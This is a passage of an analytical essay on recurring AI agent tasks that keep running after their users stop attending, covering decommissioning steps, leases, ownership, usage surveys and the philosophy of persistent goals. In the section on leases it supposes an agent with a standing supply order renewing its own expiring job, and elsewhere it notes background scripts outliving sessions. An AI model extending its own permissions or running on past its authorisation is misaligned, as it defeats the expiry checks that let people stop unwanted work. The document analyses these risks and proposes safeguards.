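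Deleting an agent doesn't necessarily remove its access. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*, which promotes Sprinto's compliance software, describes an agent that shares a token with two other automations. Once the agent is gone, nobody can tell which of the token's permissions the other two need. One specialist in IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* recommends a separate key for every agent and uses a key manager that grants access on demand, so the agent never holds the credential. Another warns that after an agent's account is retired in one company's system, a trust setting in another company's system may still accept it.

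Before a firm retires an agent, it must also find the work the agent has left unfinished. The advice in IT Brew and Help Net Security, applied to the price check, comes to roughly these steps:

1. Review the agent's recent activity. IT Brew's interviewee suggests the last 60 days, which would catch the daily check but could miss a job that runs once a quarter.
2. List the queued jobs and the tasks the agent has passed to other agents. The firm can throw away a half-written report, but a payment already sent to the bank takes more work to reverse.
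3. Find out who or what uses the results. The warehouse might rely on the agent's purchase log even though the buyer has stopped reading the summaries.
4. Deactivate the agent before deleting it, and keep its prompts and settings so that someone can restore it quickly.
5. Revoke its keys and tokens, and test them after the shutdown.
6. Record when the firm disabled the agent's identity and when anything last acted under it. If the last action came later, something is still running.

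The third step is the hardest, because nobody may know about the dependency. Help Net Security gives an example in which an agent keeps a customer record up to date and a renewal system reads it every Monday. If someone deletes the agent, the renewal system will keep running but send quotes based on old information.

The specialists differ on how much to keep. One of IT Brew's interviewees describes cleaning up until it is almost as if the agent had never existed. Help Net Security recommends that the firm keep enough to explain past decisions, including the model, prompt and data in use on the day of each decision. For example, a rejected loan applicant's lawyer might ask for reasons two years later. The firm can keep the records and still remove the agent's access, as long as the stored files contain no working passwords and no later agent loads them as instructions.

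Blycha and colleagues propose a more formal system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. A registry would link each agent to a legally responsible person, and other organisations would check that the agent's authority was still valid before dealing with it. Revoking that authority would also invalidate the credentials of all the sub-agents below it. The system would record when the authority was legally revoked and when the agent actually stopped, so that people could measure the gap. This would address much of the June problem, but only among organisations that had joined. Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own design, and as of November 2026 they had not published their simulation results.

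### How a lease works

A *lease* is permission that lapses at a set time unless someone renews it. Without one, the price check runs until somebody stops it. A 30-day lease would end it after 30 days unless somebody renewed the lease, even if nobody had noticed that the buyer was gone. Claude Code's seven-day limit on recurring tasks has the same effect, except that it can't be renewed.

Computer networks have long used leases. A home router usually lends each laptop a network address for a limited time, and the laptop renews the lease while it is still connected. Once the laptop is gone, the lease runs out and the router can reuse the address. The laptop can safely renew its own lease because a renewal only has to show that the laptop is still there, whereas renewing the price check has to show that a person still wants the parts.

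The right length depends on the cost of renewing and the cost of letting an orphan run. Let *L* be the length of the lease in years, *r* the cost of one renewal, *c* the yearly cost of an orphaned task and λ the expected number of times a year that the task becomes orphaned. The task needs 1/*L* renewals a year, which cost *r*/*L*. If it becomes orphaned at a random point in the lease, it runs for another *L*/2 on average. The expected cost per year is therefore

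*r*/*L* + λ*cL*/2,

which is lowest when *L* = √(2*r*/(λ*c*)).

Suppose a renewal takes $5 of somebody's time and λ is 0.2, an invented figure meaning that a task becomes orphaned once every five years on average. The price check can spend $47,400 a year on unwanted parts, so its best lease is about 12 days. For a weekly summary that costs $50 a year in model use, the best lease is a year. A single lease length for every task would therefore be too long for the price check or too short for the summary.

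The calculation so far leaves out the chance that a useful job stops because its owner missed the renewal. If that happens at one renewal in 50 and each mistaken stop costs $1,000, each renewal costs an extra $20 on average, and the best lease for the price check rises to nearly four weeks. Sending a warning a few days before expiry would reduce this cost, as would suspending the job instead of deleting it. Neither helps much if the warning never reaches the people who depend on the job, like the staff who send out the renewal quotes in the earlier example.

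The formula also depends on people thinking before they renew. A firm with 500 tasks on 12-day leases would need about 15,000 renewals a year, and most owners would soon approve them without reading them. Automatic renewal removes the decision altogether, so the price check runs until somebody stops it, just as it did without a lease.

An agent might also renew its own permission. For example, one with a standing order to keep the firm stocked could reasonably treat an expiring job as a threat to supply and create a new one. Hermes avoids part of this problem by not letting scheduled runs use its scheduling tool. A stronger safeguard is to make renewal require a login that neither the agent nor its scripts can use.

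Short-lived credentials have a similar weakness. Help Net Security recommends credentials that expire quickly and allow only one action, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen key. But many systems automatically issue a new token whenever the software requests one. If the price check can get a new token every morning, it can run for years on tokens that each last only a few minutes. Expiry can stop a forgotten task only if a person has to approve the permission to issue new tokens.

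A lease on the scheduled job stops new runs, but a background script left behind by an earlier run could still buy with its copy of the supplier password. A lease on the supplier login stops both from buying. It may also help with the legal position. In the architecture that Blycha and colleagues propose, an outside organisation that hasn't heard of a revocation stops accepting the credential when it expires, so the expiry date limits how long anyone can rely on authority that has already ended.

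### Named owners and transfers

Many firms would find it easier to give every agent a named owner. Help Net Security recommends assigning an owner and a review date when the agent starts work. A commentary in SC Media, a security publication, argues that a human owner should remain accountable for what each agent may do. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity so that investigators can distinguish the agent's actions from the owner's.

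A named owner gives the supplier, the finance department or a worried colleague somebody to contact. But recording an owner doesn't make that person pay attention, and after they leave, the record may name nobody else. In the price case, for example, the buyer was properly documented as the owner until 30 April.

When an employee leaves, a firm can transfer their agents to a manager. SC Media warns against shutting down every agent a departing employee created, because one of them may support a critical process. If the firm moves the price check to the purchasing manager, the work continues, and someone with the right to stop it is responsible for it. The firm remains the legal principal throughout. A private person who uses an agent to order groceries has no manager. After that person dies, responsibility for the agent falls to whoever handles the estate, who may not know that it exists.

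| Remedy | The buyer stays but forgets the order | The buyer leaves the firm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease | The job stops when the term ends, unless someone renews it without thinking | The same | It also stops useful jobs whose owners miss the renewal |
| Named owner | The job continues | The job continues until someone acts on the record | The record goes out of date |
| Transfer to a manager | Nothing triggers a transfer | The job continues under someone who can stop it | The manager may not know why the job exists |

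The manager may lack important context, since even the files that come with an agent reassigned through Microsoft's tool may not mention the pump. A manager who receives 40 unfamiliar agents at once will probably leave them running, because stopping the wrong one would cause trouble immediately, while an unnecessary order might go unnoticed for months.

The firm could combine a transfer with a short lease. When the buyer resigns, the price check would move to the purchasing manager with a two-week term, during which it could report prices but not place orders. To renew it, the manager would have to give a reason, such as the product that needs the part. If nobody replied, the firm would suspend the job and disable its login, but keep the prompt and the order history in case someone later asked why the parts had stopped arriving.

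## How often tasks go on after their users have stopped

A purchasing manager who inherits 40 unfamiliar agents needs to know how many of them still have a user. Answering that question for AI agents in general would take three separate counts:

- the share of agent sessions that leave behind something that can still act, such as a script, a spawned agent or a timer
- the share of recurring jobs whose user no longer attends to them
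- the actions those jobs take after the user has stopped attending, such as purchases, messages and changes to files

No public source appears to give all three, and most give none of them directly. The nearest evidence comes from platform records of work that starts without a person, AI developers' studies of how people use their products, and surveys paid for by companies that sell security software. Public bug reports can confirm that a product sometimes leaves programs running, but they don't show how often this happens, because people don't usually report sessions that end cleanly. Laboratory tests of stop commands don't show this either.

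### Work that starts without a user

The largest set of figures comes from *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of a two-week sample of records from a working platform for general-purpose agents. The team includes staff of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The sample holds 1.42 million tasks in 948,400 sessions, ranging from coding and testing to data analysis and office tasks.

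Automated activation started 35.83% of the tasks, or about 509,000, and users started the rest. The median automated task lasted 7.6 seconds, compared with 21.1 seconds for tasks that users started. Model requests in automated tasks also carried about half as much text. Users started most of their tasks during working hours, while automated starts were spread fairly evenly over the day, so many automated tasks presumably ran while nobody was at a desk. Fewer than one in 1,000 tool calls in automated tasks were questions to the user.

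Many of the automated tasks belonged to recurring groups, which repeat the same work. Most of these recurring tasks ran far more often than the buyer's daily price check, and 88.3% were in groups that typically repeated every 30 minutes or faster. The median gap between runs was 30 minutes when Zheng and colleagues counted each group once, but 5.5 minutes when they weighted groups by their number of tasks.

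An estimate of forgotten work depends on whether it counts jobs or runs. A job that runs every 5.5 minutes starts about 260 times a day. If a firm has 260 daily jobs whose output people read and one forgotten job that runs every 5.5 minutes, the forgotten job is one of 261 jobs but accounts for about half of all runs.

The records don't show whether anyone still wanted the work, and two weeks is too short to tell a user who has forgotten a job from one who is on holiday. Some automated starts may also have been triggered by events, such as incoming emails, rather than by timers. The 35.83% is therefore an upper limit on the share of this platform's tasks that belonged to orphaned recurring jobs, and the true share could be much lower.

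Other data suggest that a high share of automated activity isn't limited to one company. In the sessions collected for *TraceDance* (2026), a system that builds tests of agent behaviour from real use, people wrote 74.8% of the input turns in Claude Code but only 30.8% in OpenClaw. The harness generated the rest, including reminders, skill instructions and scheduled heartbeats. These messages reach the model with the same "user" label as a person's own, so a researcher who counted every message with that label as a sign of a person would overstate how often OpenClaw's users were present by a factor of about three.

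*Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) found that people who used agents made up 19.5% of observed users on FASRC, a research computing cluster, but submitted 55.8% of the jobs. Their jobs took 29.1% of the CPU time and 42.7% of the GPU time. Jobs on such a cluster usually wait in a queue, so they may well run after the session that submitted them has ended. But clusters tend to limit how long each job can run, so a forgotten task is unlikely to keep running for months.

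In the two-week trial by Shapira and colleagues, however, heartbeats and scheduled jobs often failed to fire. Someone had to notice the failure, restart the job or prompt the agent by hand, so most of the seemingly autonomous actions still involved a person. The trial used an early version of one product, and the Ant Group records show automated starts working at scale. Still, a firm that relied only on its schedule to count running jobs would include some that had stopped without anyone noticing.

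### What developers' usage studies leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic could probably answer the question from their own records. Both published large usage studies in 2026, but neither study was designed to answer it.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured how long OpenAI's Codex worked for each user in a day. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours. An employee at the 99th percentile had them running for about 71 hours, the equivalent of three agents working around the clock. One person can't closely follow that much work, so some of it must have gone on unsupervised.

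But the measure leaves out the cases that matter most here. Johnston and colleagues exclude non-interactive turns, such as those that a batch script starts, and subtract any gap of more than 30 minutes, because a long gap often means that the agent is waiting for its user. Both choices make sense in a study of how much work agents do, but they mean that an agent that asked a question on Friday and never got an answer adds nothing to the total after its last reply.

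Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) draws on continuous samples that show usage hour by hour, but its main findings include no count of scheduled or unattended runs. In the report, the median Claude Code session that produces a blog post or article contains a single human prompt, compared with 13 rounds of back-and-forth for the median such conversation in Anthropic's chat and office products. A single prompt doesn't show that the user left, because the writer may have watched the whole run and then edited the article by hand.

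The hourly data might be more informative if Anthropic separated scheduled requests from those people make themselves. Requests for news peak at 7 a.m. local time. Anthropic attributes this to people's daily habits, which is probably mostly right, but a morning news summary is also an obvious task to schedule. Some of those requests may come from scheduled tasks whose owners no longer read the results.

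Both companies sell the usage they measure, so they have more reason to publish evidence of long, delegated work than figures on how much of that work goes unread.

### What the security surveys count

Security companies ask about the problem more directly, but they ask staff about their organisations and don't observe individual jobs. Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports on an online survey from January 2026, with 418 responses from IT and security professionals. Token Security, which sells software for finding and managing agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, while the Alliance's own analysts worked on the results. Only 21% of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and only 19% were highly confident that they fully retired them.

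The survey's best-known number is in the title of its press release, Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). The title overstates the finding, which is that 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. Once discovered, those agents were no longer unknown. "Unknown" also means unknown to the security team, so an unknown agent can still have an attentive user, such as somebody in marketing who built it and reads its output every day.

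The 82% is also a share of organisations, so we can infer very little from it about the share of agents. Suppose every firm runs 100 agents, and each has the same independent chance *p* of being discovered unexpectedly during the year. The chance that a firm finds at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^100, which reaches 82% when *p* is only 1.7%. For firms with thousands of agents, a far lower *p* would be enough.

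The figures on decommissioning have a different weakness, since a firm with no formal process may still delete agents promptly, and not every firm may follow the process it has. The figures are better evidence of how long an orphaned task would last than of how many such tasks exist, because a firm with no routine for retiring agents has to wait for somebody to notice the bill, the parcels or a fault.

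Human review may limit what an orphaned agent could do. In the same survey, 53% of organisations let agents act alone on low-risk tasks but required human review of riskier ones, and only 13% reported fully autonomous models. If the buyer's firm is among the 53%, a forgotten price check might go on placing small orders, but a large order would wait indefinitely for approval.

Delinea, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, surveyed IT and security leaders and other employees for its 2026 report. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, 42% of the leaders had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Some firms revoke access on a schedule, leave it in place until an audit, or rely on employees to disconnect the tool. The 42% doesn't measure how many sessions leave access behind, since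 a person can remove it by hand. An agent may also keep running after its access is removed, because some firms can revoke a credential at once but need longer to end the session using it.

In the same survey, 99.7% of leaders said their organisation had a formal policy on the data that AI tools could access, but only 57% said their policies were documented and enforced well enough for them to understand what data the tools were allowed to reach. All such answers call for caution, because it is easy to say yes when asked about having a policy.

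These surveys are more useful for explaining why firms can't count the actions themselves. Only 36% of Delinea's IT respondents could always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data back to the person who authorised it. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026), 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell human activity from agent activity. That figure appears to come from the January survey of 228 IT and security professionals described in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026). In that survey, 67% of organisations used agents to automate tasks.

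Suppose a buyer's account ordered 100 units on 10 June. If the buyer left the firm on 30 April, the firm's log is enough to show that something is wrong. But if the buyer still works there and forgot about the standing order in February, the log entry looks like any other purchase.

### Dormant agents and active orphans

Arrakis Security, which sells protection for AI agents, has better data in one respect, because it measured activity rather than asking for opinions. Over 12 weeks it examined thousands of agents in its customers' production systems. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports that about 76% of the enabled agents hadn't run in 60 days and 44% hadn't run in 180. Arrakis's customers may not resemble other firms, since a company that buys such a product probably has many agents or a particular worry about them.

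The 76% is the share of agents that had not run for 60 days, not the share that go on working after their users have forgotten them. These dormant agents did nothing in that time, and the risk is the access they keep. About a quarter of them would start in response to a request from outside the organisation that they had no way to verify, and could then use their stored logins. A dormant purchasing agent that would buy nothing by itself could therefore let a stranger spend the firm's money.

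The buyer's forgotten price check would not be in the 76%, because it ran this morning. Whether an agent runs and whether anyone attends to it are separate questions, so a count needs four boxes:

| | It has run recently | It hasn't run for a long time |
|---|---|---|
| **A user still attends to it** | An ordinary job, such as a price check whose summaries the buyer reads | A job that is rare by design, such as an annual stock count |
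| **No user attends to it** | An active orphan, such as the price check after the buyer stops reading | A dormant orphan, such as an agent built for a finished project and never switched off |

Arrakis counted the right-hand column without splitting it by row. The remaining 24% must include all active orphans, except those that run less often than every 60 days, along with every healthy agent in regular use. A firm that looks for forgotten agents by sorting them by date of last run will find the dormant ones first, with the price check at the bottom of the list.

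Some of the agents in the right-hand column are idle by design. Weekly and monthly jobs never go 60 days without a run, but a quarterly job that runs every 91 days is more than 60 days past its last run about a third of the time. If quarterly jobs are spread evenly over the calendar, about two will have run within 60 days for each one that looks dormant. Only 24% of the agents had run that recently, so quarterly jobs could explain at most 12 of the 76 percentage points.

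The assumption of an even spread may be wrong, because firms tend to run quarterly jobs at the end of the quarter. If Arrakis had counted in mid-September, every job that last ran on 30 June would have looked dormant. The 180-day figure is more reliable, because only agents meant to run once or twice a year could be wrongly counted as dormant. We therefore have decent evidence that a large share of the enabled agents at these firms had fallen out of use, but none about how many of the running agents had lost their users.

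A user's absence doesn't prove that a task has been orphaned. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that starts choosing and carrying out tasks when its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. Its policy limits it to inspection, reports, building tools and reversible maintenance on the local machine, and rules out payments and publishing. If a user sets this up and goes to bed, their absence is part of the arrangement. A study that assumed every overnight run was unattended and every unattended run was forgotten would wrongly count this session as a failure.

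### An estimate with invented numbers

Without measurements, it is still possible to see which quantities matter most. Orphaned jobs build up like water in a tank, so the number at any moment depends on how fast new ones arrive and how long each one stays. When both are steady,

number of orphaned jobs = new orphaned jobs per month × average months until someone stops them.

In an invented example, a firm's staff create 400 recurring jobs a month. One job in 20 eventually loses its user, so 20 jobs are orphaned each month. An orphaned job runs for nine months on average before somebody notices and stops it. The firm therefore has 20 × 9 = 180 orphaned jobs at any time. If each runs once a day, they produce about 5,400 runs a month.

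All of these inputs are guesses, and the result moves a long way with them:

| Invented case | New orphans a month | Average time until stopped | Orphaned jobs at any time | Runs a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 20 | 9 months | 180 | 5,400 |
| Few losses, quick discovery | 4 | 3 months | 12 | 360 |
| Many losses, slow discovery | 40 | 18 months | 720 | 21,600 |
| Main case, with a run every 30 minutes | 20 | 9 months | 180 | 259,200 |
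| Main case, with a 30-day lease | 20 | At most 1 month | At most 20 | At most 600 |

Under the lease, an orphaned job runs for about 15 days on average instead of nine months, which leaves the firm with about 10 orphaned jobs and 300 runs a month. Automatic renewal would increase those numbers. If two of the 20 jobs orphaned each month renewed themselves and lasted the full nine months, the firm would have 27 orphaned jobs, 18 from those renewals and nine from the rest. A tenth of the newly orphaned jobs would then account for two-thirds of the total.

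The harm from these runs depends on what the jobs do. In the ten-week example, the price check ran 56 times without anyone reading its summaries, and two of those runs placed an order. If all 180 jobs behaved like that, their 5,400 runs a month would lead to about 190 purchases. If most of them only wrote summaries, the result would be some model usage and a few full inboxes.

The share of jobs that are orphaned at any one time can be much higher than one in 20, because nobody stops an orphan on purpose. If users attend to each new job for six months on average, the firm has 2,400 attended jobs, and the 180 orphans are 7% of the total. But if users typically delete a job after one month, there are only 400 attended jobs, and the orphans are 31%. A firm whose staff delete jobs quickly could therefore have a higher percentage of orphans than a firm whose staff keep jobs for longer, even if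 both have the same number of orphans.

Growth, by contrast, makes the current count of orphaned jobs lower than it will be later. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of weekly active Codex users rose more than fivefold between January and June 2026. If the invented firm's new orphaned jobs had grown at that rate to reach 20 a month, it would have only about 60 orphaned jobs now, because few people were creating jobs nine months ago. Even if the monthly number then stayed at 20, the total would keep rising towards 180 over the next nine months. A low count in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that the count will be low in 2027.

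### A study that would measure the real values

A company that runs a scheduler for agents could measure most of this from its own records. It would follow every recurring job created in one month until somebody deleted it or the study ended 18 months later. It would record whether a person, a timer or an event started each run, much as Zheng and colleagues label their tasks, and whether a person or the harness wrote each message. It could then find the last date on which a person did something such as open a report, reply, give an approval or edit the prompt.

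Satisfied users can be as silent as those who have forgotten their jobs, so the researchers would need to take a random sample of users whose jobs had shown no sign of a person for 60 days and ask whether they still wanted them. If a user didn't reply, the researchers could check whether that person was still in the staff directory. For jobs that only send reports, they could also pause the reports for two weeks and see whether anyone complained. If half of the silent jobs turned out to have a satisfied user, the researchers would halve their first estimate.

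The researchers would need a random sample of about 1,800 jobs to measure a rate of about one in 20 to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. The invented firm creates that many jobs in less than five months.

Leaving out orphans that are still running when the study ends would make the average lifetime too short, because they are likely to be the longest-lived. Statisticians have standard methods for handling this, developed for medical trials in which some patients outlive the study. Using a single snapshot would make the average too long, because a job that goes unnoticed for 18 months is twice as likely to appear in it as one that goes unnoticed for nine.

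Background scripts don't appear on any schedule, so counting what sessions leave behind needs a different method. The researchers could run a sample of sessions in containers and list the processes, timers, remote agents and changed instruction files when each session ended. They would check again a day and a week later to see what had survived, and read the conversation to see whether the user had asked for it. If none of 3,000 sessions left anything unintended behind, the true rate would very probably be below one in 1,000 sessions.

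The study should count each change that an agent makes to something outside its own files after the last sign of a person. It should list purchases, payments and sent messages separately from log entries, and note which of them somebody could still reverse. Otherwise, the entries from a heartbeat that finds nothing to do 48 times a day would obscure the two orders that cost the firm $7,900.

Only a provider or a large operator holds such records, and a provider may earn money from every run of a forgotten job, so it would be better if outside researchers set the definitions. Zheng and colleagues plan to release anonymised traces from their platform. If the release covered a year and gave the date on which a person last interacted with each job, outsiders could do much of the analysis themselves.

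## Whether a goal can persist when no agent does

A study like that could count the parts a price check buys after its buyer has gone, but it couldn't settle whether anything was still trying to buy them. A river can wear away its bank for centuries without having a goal, while a colleague who keeps ordering the parts out of habit does have one, however pointless. The price check seems to fall somewhere between the two.

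### The argument and a gap in it

Someone who thinks that a goal persists in such cases could argue from three premises:

1. *Lasting influence*: the buyer's objective goes on shaping events after the buyer has stopped attending to it.
2. *Adaptation*: the actions adjust to obstacles in ways that serve the objective.
3. *No lasting agent*: no single agent is there throughout, because the buyer has left and each instance ends within minutes.

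The conclusion is that a goal persists although no agent does.

Lasting influence isn't enough for a goal to persist. A land mine can serve the purpose of an army that disbanded decades ago, but few people would say the mine has a goal, since it does nothing to reach one. The adaptation premise adds the ability to adjust when circumstances change, which the mine lacks. If the supplier starts selling the part by the box, for example, an instance can work out the unit price and carry on.

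Even if all three premises are true, they establish only that one text lasts and that useful actions follow from it, not that one goal lasts. Two instances can read "keep us stocked at a low price" differently, as in the earlier example, so the same text can produce two goals. The $40 rule avoids this problem, so the argument works better for precise orders, even though vague ones leave more room for adaptation.

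### What remains is a text

An obvious objection to the lasting-influence premise is that the goal was the buyer's, and only a text remains once the buyer has gone. Research on language models gives this some support. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), a proposal for judging whether an AI system keeps a stable identity, defines goal persistence as the ability to keep objectives in force until completion, revision or expiry. It argues that current models lack this ability because they rebuild their objectives from the latest prompt at each turn. In its example, a model drops its aim of giving accurate information to be agreeable when a user claims that vaccines cause autism.

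That weakness matters less in a scheduled run, where no user is present to please and the prompt contains the order word for word. But the description of the mechanism still applies, because the agent doesn't retain the objective overnight and the harness has to supply it again each morning.

Philosophers have a more general version of the reply. They use *intentionality* for the property of being about something. A buyer's belief that the part costs $38 is about the price, and so is the number on a price tag. The number is about the price only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is *derived*, while the belief's is, on a common view, *original*. According to *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, one of the most influential arguments against the possibility of thinking computers holds that their intentionality is parasitic on that of their programmers.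 John Searle held a similar view. On this account, the order is about pump parts because the buyer meant pump parts, and when the buyer and the firm stop wanting them, there is no one left who does.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett accepted that the intentionality of computers is derived and argued that ours is too. Natural selection shaped human bodies as survival machines for genes, so on his account our purposes derive from the role we play for genes. He gave the example of an American drinks machine that accepts quarters and is moved to Panama, where a local coin of the same size and weight sets off the same internal state. Whether that state now registers a quarter or the Panamanian coin depends on what people use the machine for, and nothing inside the machine settles it. Dennett thought that nothing inside us settles what our thoughts are about either.

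If Dennett is right that people have only derived goals, then derived goals can be real goals. Many philosophers think he is wrong. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) distinguishes four claims he might be making, ranging from "humans lack original intentionality" to "there is no such thing", and argues that he fails to establish any of them for the contents of thoughts.

Assessing the price order doesn't require resolving this dispute. A will gets all its meaning from the person who wrote it, yet an executor can carry it out after that person dies, so derived meaning can outlast its source and go on directing action. The objection shows only that nobody wants the parts any more. Anyone who thinks a goal requires somebody who wants its object should reject the conclusion here.

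### What the order is for

One could ask what the order's function is, as people do with tools, instead of looking for a desire behind it. On one account, an artefact's function depends on its history, so a sundial in a museum is still for telling the time, even if nobody has read it in a century. On another account, function depends on present use, and the sundial is now for display.

The two accounts differ on the orphaned order. On the historical account, its function is still to supply the pump line, and it works correctly each month even though the line no longer exists. On the present-use account, it lost its function when nobody needed the parts, but it could gain a new one. If the warehouse manager noticed the parts piling up and began reselling them at a profit, the same text and the same purchases would serve a different purpose, as the drinks machine did in Panama.

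Neither account gives the order a goal of its own, because functions come from makers or users. But Dennett also proposed a test for having goals that doesn't depend on where they came from. Someone can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up or from how it was designed to work. A third method, the *intentional stance*, is to assume that the thing has beliefs and goals and predict that it will do whatever is rational given them. A person playing a chess computer rarely knows its program, but can still predict its replies by looking for good moves. For Dennett, a thing has goals if this method predicts its behaviour reliably and well, and having goals consists in nothing more than that.

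Computer scientists often use the stance more cautiously. Creel's master's thesis on the logic of intention, *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (2005), treats the stance as merely a tool for dealing with complex systems. Creel quotes the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who thought it legitimate to attribute beliefs or wants to a machine when doing so expresses the same information as it would about a person. Creel also warns that one common definition of an agent is broad enough to include thermostats and Unix daemons, which are background programs similar to the buyer's script. Programmers can work with both without attributing mental states to them.

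The looping script's code is enough to predict everything it does. Saying that the script "wants cheap parts" would lead to worse predictions, because something that wanted cheap parts would adapt to a change to box pricing, and the script doesn't. An agent that tries to keep 300 units in the warehouse is different. Nobody could list in advance the steps it might take, but "it will try to get the stock back to 300" is a good guide to its behavior. The same prediction even applies to next month's instance, which doesn't exist yet. On the intentional stance, the goal outlasts the buyer for as long as such predictions keep working.

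### Adapting within a run and across runs

The adaptation premise is false for a plain script. For an agent, it is true within a run, but perhaps not from one run to the next. If the supplier's page stops loading, Monday's instance might get the price from the supplier's catalogue instead. Tuesday's instance starts from the same prompt, reaches the same broken page and has to find the catalogue itself. Over a month, 28 instances might find it and two might give up. In the purchase records, this would look like steady adaptation, though no instance had learned anything from another.

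Whether this matters depends on the obstacle. If one instance can get past it in one run, finding the same solution every morning produces nearly the same result as remembering it. But suppose the supplier now requires customers to apply for an account, and approval takes a week. Monday's instance applies, and Tuesday's instance, which has no record of this, applies again. By Friday the supplier has five applications and may well reject them all. In a case like this, the runs serve the objective only if stored information connects them.

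Some platforms provide that connection. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, a guide for programmers, describes agents that last for weeks or months although the platform shuts them down whenever they are idle. Saved state, database tables, schedules and checkpoints survive a shutdown. Variables in memory, running timers and unfinished network requests don't, and neither does the model's line of reasoning. The guide describes three ways to reconstruct that reasoning:

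- The software can replay the whole conversation to the model, which is simple but uses a lot of text.
- Before shutting down, the agent can save a short note of what it was waiting for and what to do on success or failure.
- The agent can keep a structured plan in which each step has a status and a result.

Cloudflare considers the plan the most robust of these, because a new model call needs little more than its current step (say, 3 of 7) and the latest result. In the supplier example, the plan would show that the application had been submitted and approval was pending, so Tuesday's instance would wait. An agent can also revise the remaining steps when one fails, but the programmer has to add the replanning. In the guide's sample code, a failed step halts the plan.

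Adaptation across runs therefore occurs only where somebody has built storage for it. The more the work depends on this storage for its continuity, the harder it is to argue that no agent persists.

### The file, the timer and the model as one agent

Cloudflare describes agents as "durable identities, not always-on processes". Each agent has a name. When a request, email or alarm arrives for that name, the platform wakes the agent, loads its saved state and lets it work until it is idle again. If 10,000 agents are each active 1% of the time, about 100 are running at any moment. By Cloudflare's description, the other 9,900 still exist, although they use no computing power. If the buyer's price agent ran on such a platform, it would have existed continuously since the buyer set it up.

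A company that hosts agents has practical reasons to count them this way, since its customers need to know what will still be there next month, but that doesn't make it the right way to count for other purposes. *Synergy* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which describes an architecture for long-lived agents, sets a more demanding standard. Under its definition, an agent must be a continuous social entity, collaborate on open networks and keep improving through experience. Nie and colleagues try to sustain the agent's identity through long-term memory, notes, skills, an agenda and relationships, while the server underneath remains stateless. They don't claim to have solved person-like agency. By their standard, a price check that starts each day from a fixed prompt has hardly any identity to persist.

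Organisations may be a more helpful comparison. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit asked whether groups can be agents over and above their members. As List summarises their answer in *Group agency and social ontology*, good social science often has to attribute intentional states to groups as well as to individuals. A company can keep a policy of buying from local suppliers for 50 years, until every director who voted for it has retired. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List compares such groups with AI systems, since both are non-human and goal-directed. If a board survives the replacement of its members, perhaps a price agent survives the replacement of its instances.

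The comparison fails in several ways. Directors usually overlap, so a new one can ask an old one why the policy exists, whereas each morning's instance ends long before the next begins. A board can also meet and change its mind. List and Pettit argue that group agency has "individualistic" foundations, and between runs the price system contains no individual that could supply them. The firm is a group agent on almost any account, but it has stopped making the pump. If its goal was to supply the pump line, that goal has ended, so the order can't be carrying it on.

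The gaps between runs are a weaker objection than they may appear, because people also pursue goals in episodes. In *Resisting, Recognizing, and Returning*, a review of research on persistence, Moshontz and Hoyle (2020) point out that people pause and resume their goals many times in everyday life. Someone who studies Spanish every winter doesn't lose the goal in between. The difference is that the student remembers some Spanish on resuming, whereas the price instance starts from its prompt.

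Treating the file, timer and model as one agent would also change the conclusion, because the goal would then persist together with an agent, although a strange one that is inactive for most of the day. Judgments about whether a goal persists and whether an agent does tend to go together. Anyone who requires original intentionality will find neither once the buyer has gone, while anyone who accepts a pattern that supports good predictions can find both in the series of runs, on the same grounds.

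A goal can persist without an agent only if we apply the lenient standard to goals and the strict standard to agents. People sometimes speak of an advertising campaign's aim without supposing that the campaign is an agent, but the aims of its staff explain the phrase, and the orphaned order has no such people behind it. The claim that no single *instance* lasts is easier to defend, since it is true of every scheduled job, but it is much weaker than the claim that no agent lasts.

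### Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal

The discussion so far has used "goal" loosely. In 1990 the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave a precise definition of a *persistent goal*, as part of a logic meant to guide the design of artificial agents. Creel reproduces it. In a simpler notation, for an agent x and a state of affairs p, it comes to:

PG(p) = B(¬p) ∧ G(later p) ∧ [(B(p) ∨ B(□¬p)) before ¬G(later p)]

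¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and □ means "from now on, always". PG(p) means that x has a persistent goal of p, and B(p) means that x believes p. G(p) means that p holds in all the futures x has chosen to aim for. "Later p" means that p is false now and will be true later. "a before b" means that if b ever comes true, a comes true first.

x has a persistent goal of bringing about p if x aims for p to come true later, believes that p is false now, and won't stop aiming for it before coming to believe that p is true or that p will never be true.

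This is a stubborn kind of commitment. Someone who wants to climb a mountain can't drop the goal because it has become too expensive or because their partner has fallen ill. Levesque and Cohen themselves call such an agent fanatically committed. Their theory also allows a weaker commitment, which has a way out because it depends on a further condition. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, call that condition q. In the same simpler notation, their version is:

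PG(p, q) = B(¬p) ∧ G(◇p) ∧ [G(◇p) until (B(p) ∨ B(□¬p) ∨ B(¬q))]

The symbol ◇ means "eventually", and "a until b" means that a stays true until b is true. The condition q is a reason x has for keeping the goal, so x is free to drop the goal if x comes to believe that q is false. Usually q is a larger goal. For example, a buyer might be committed to getting parts only as long as the firm has the goal of making pumps.

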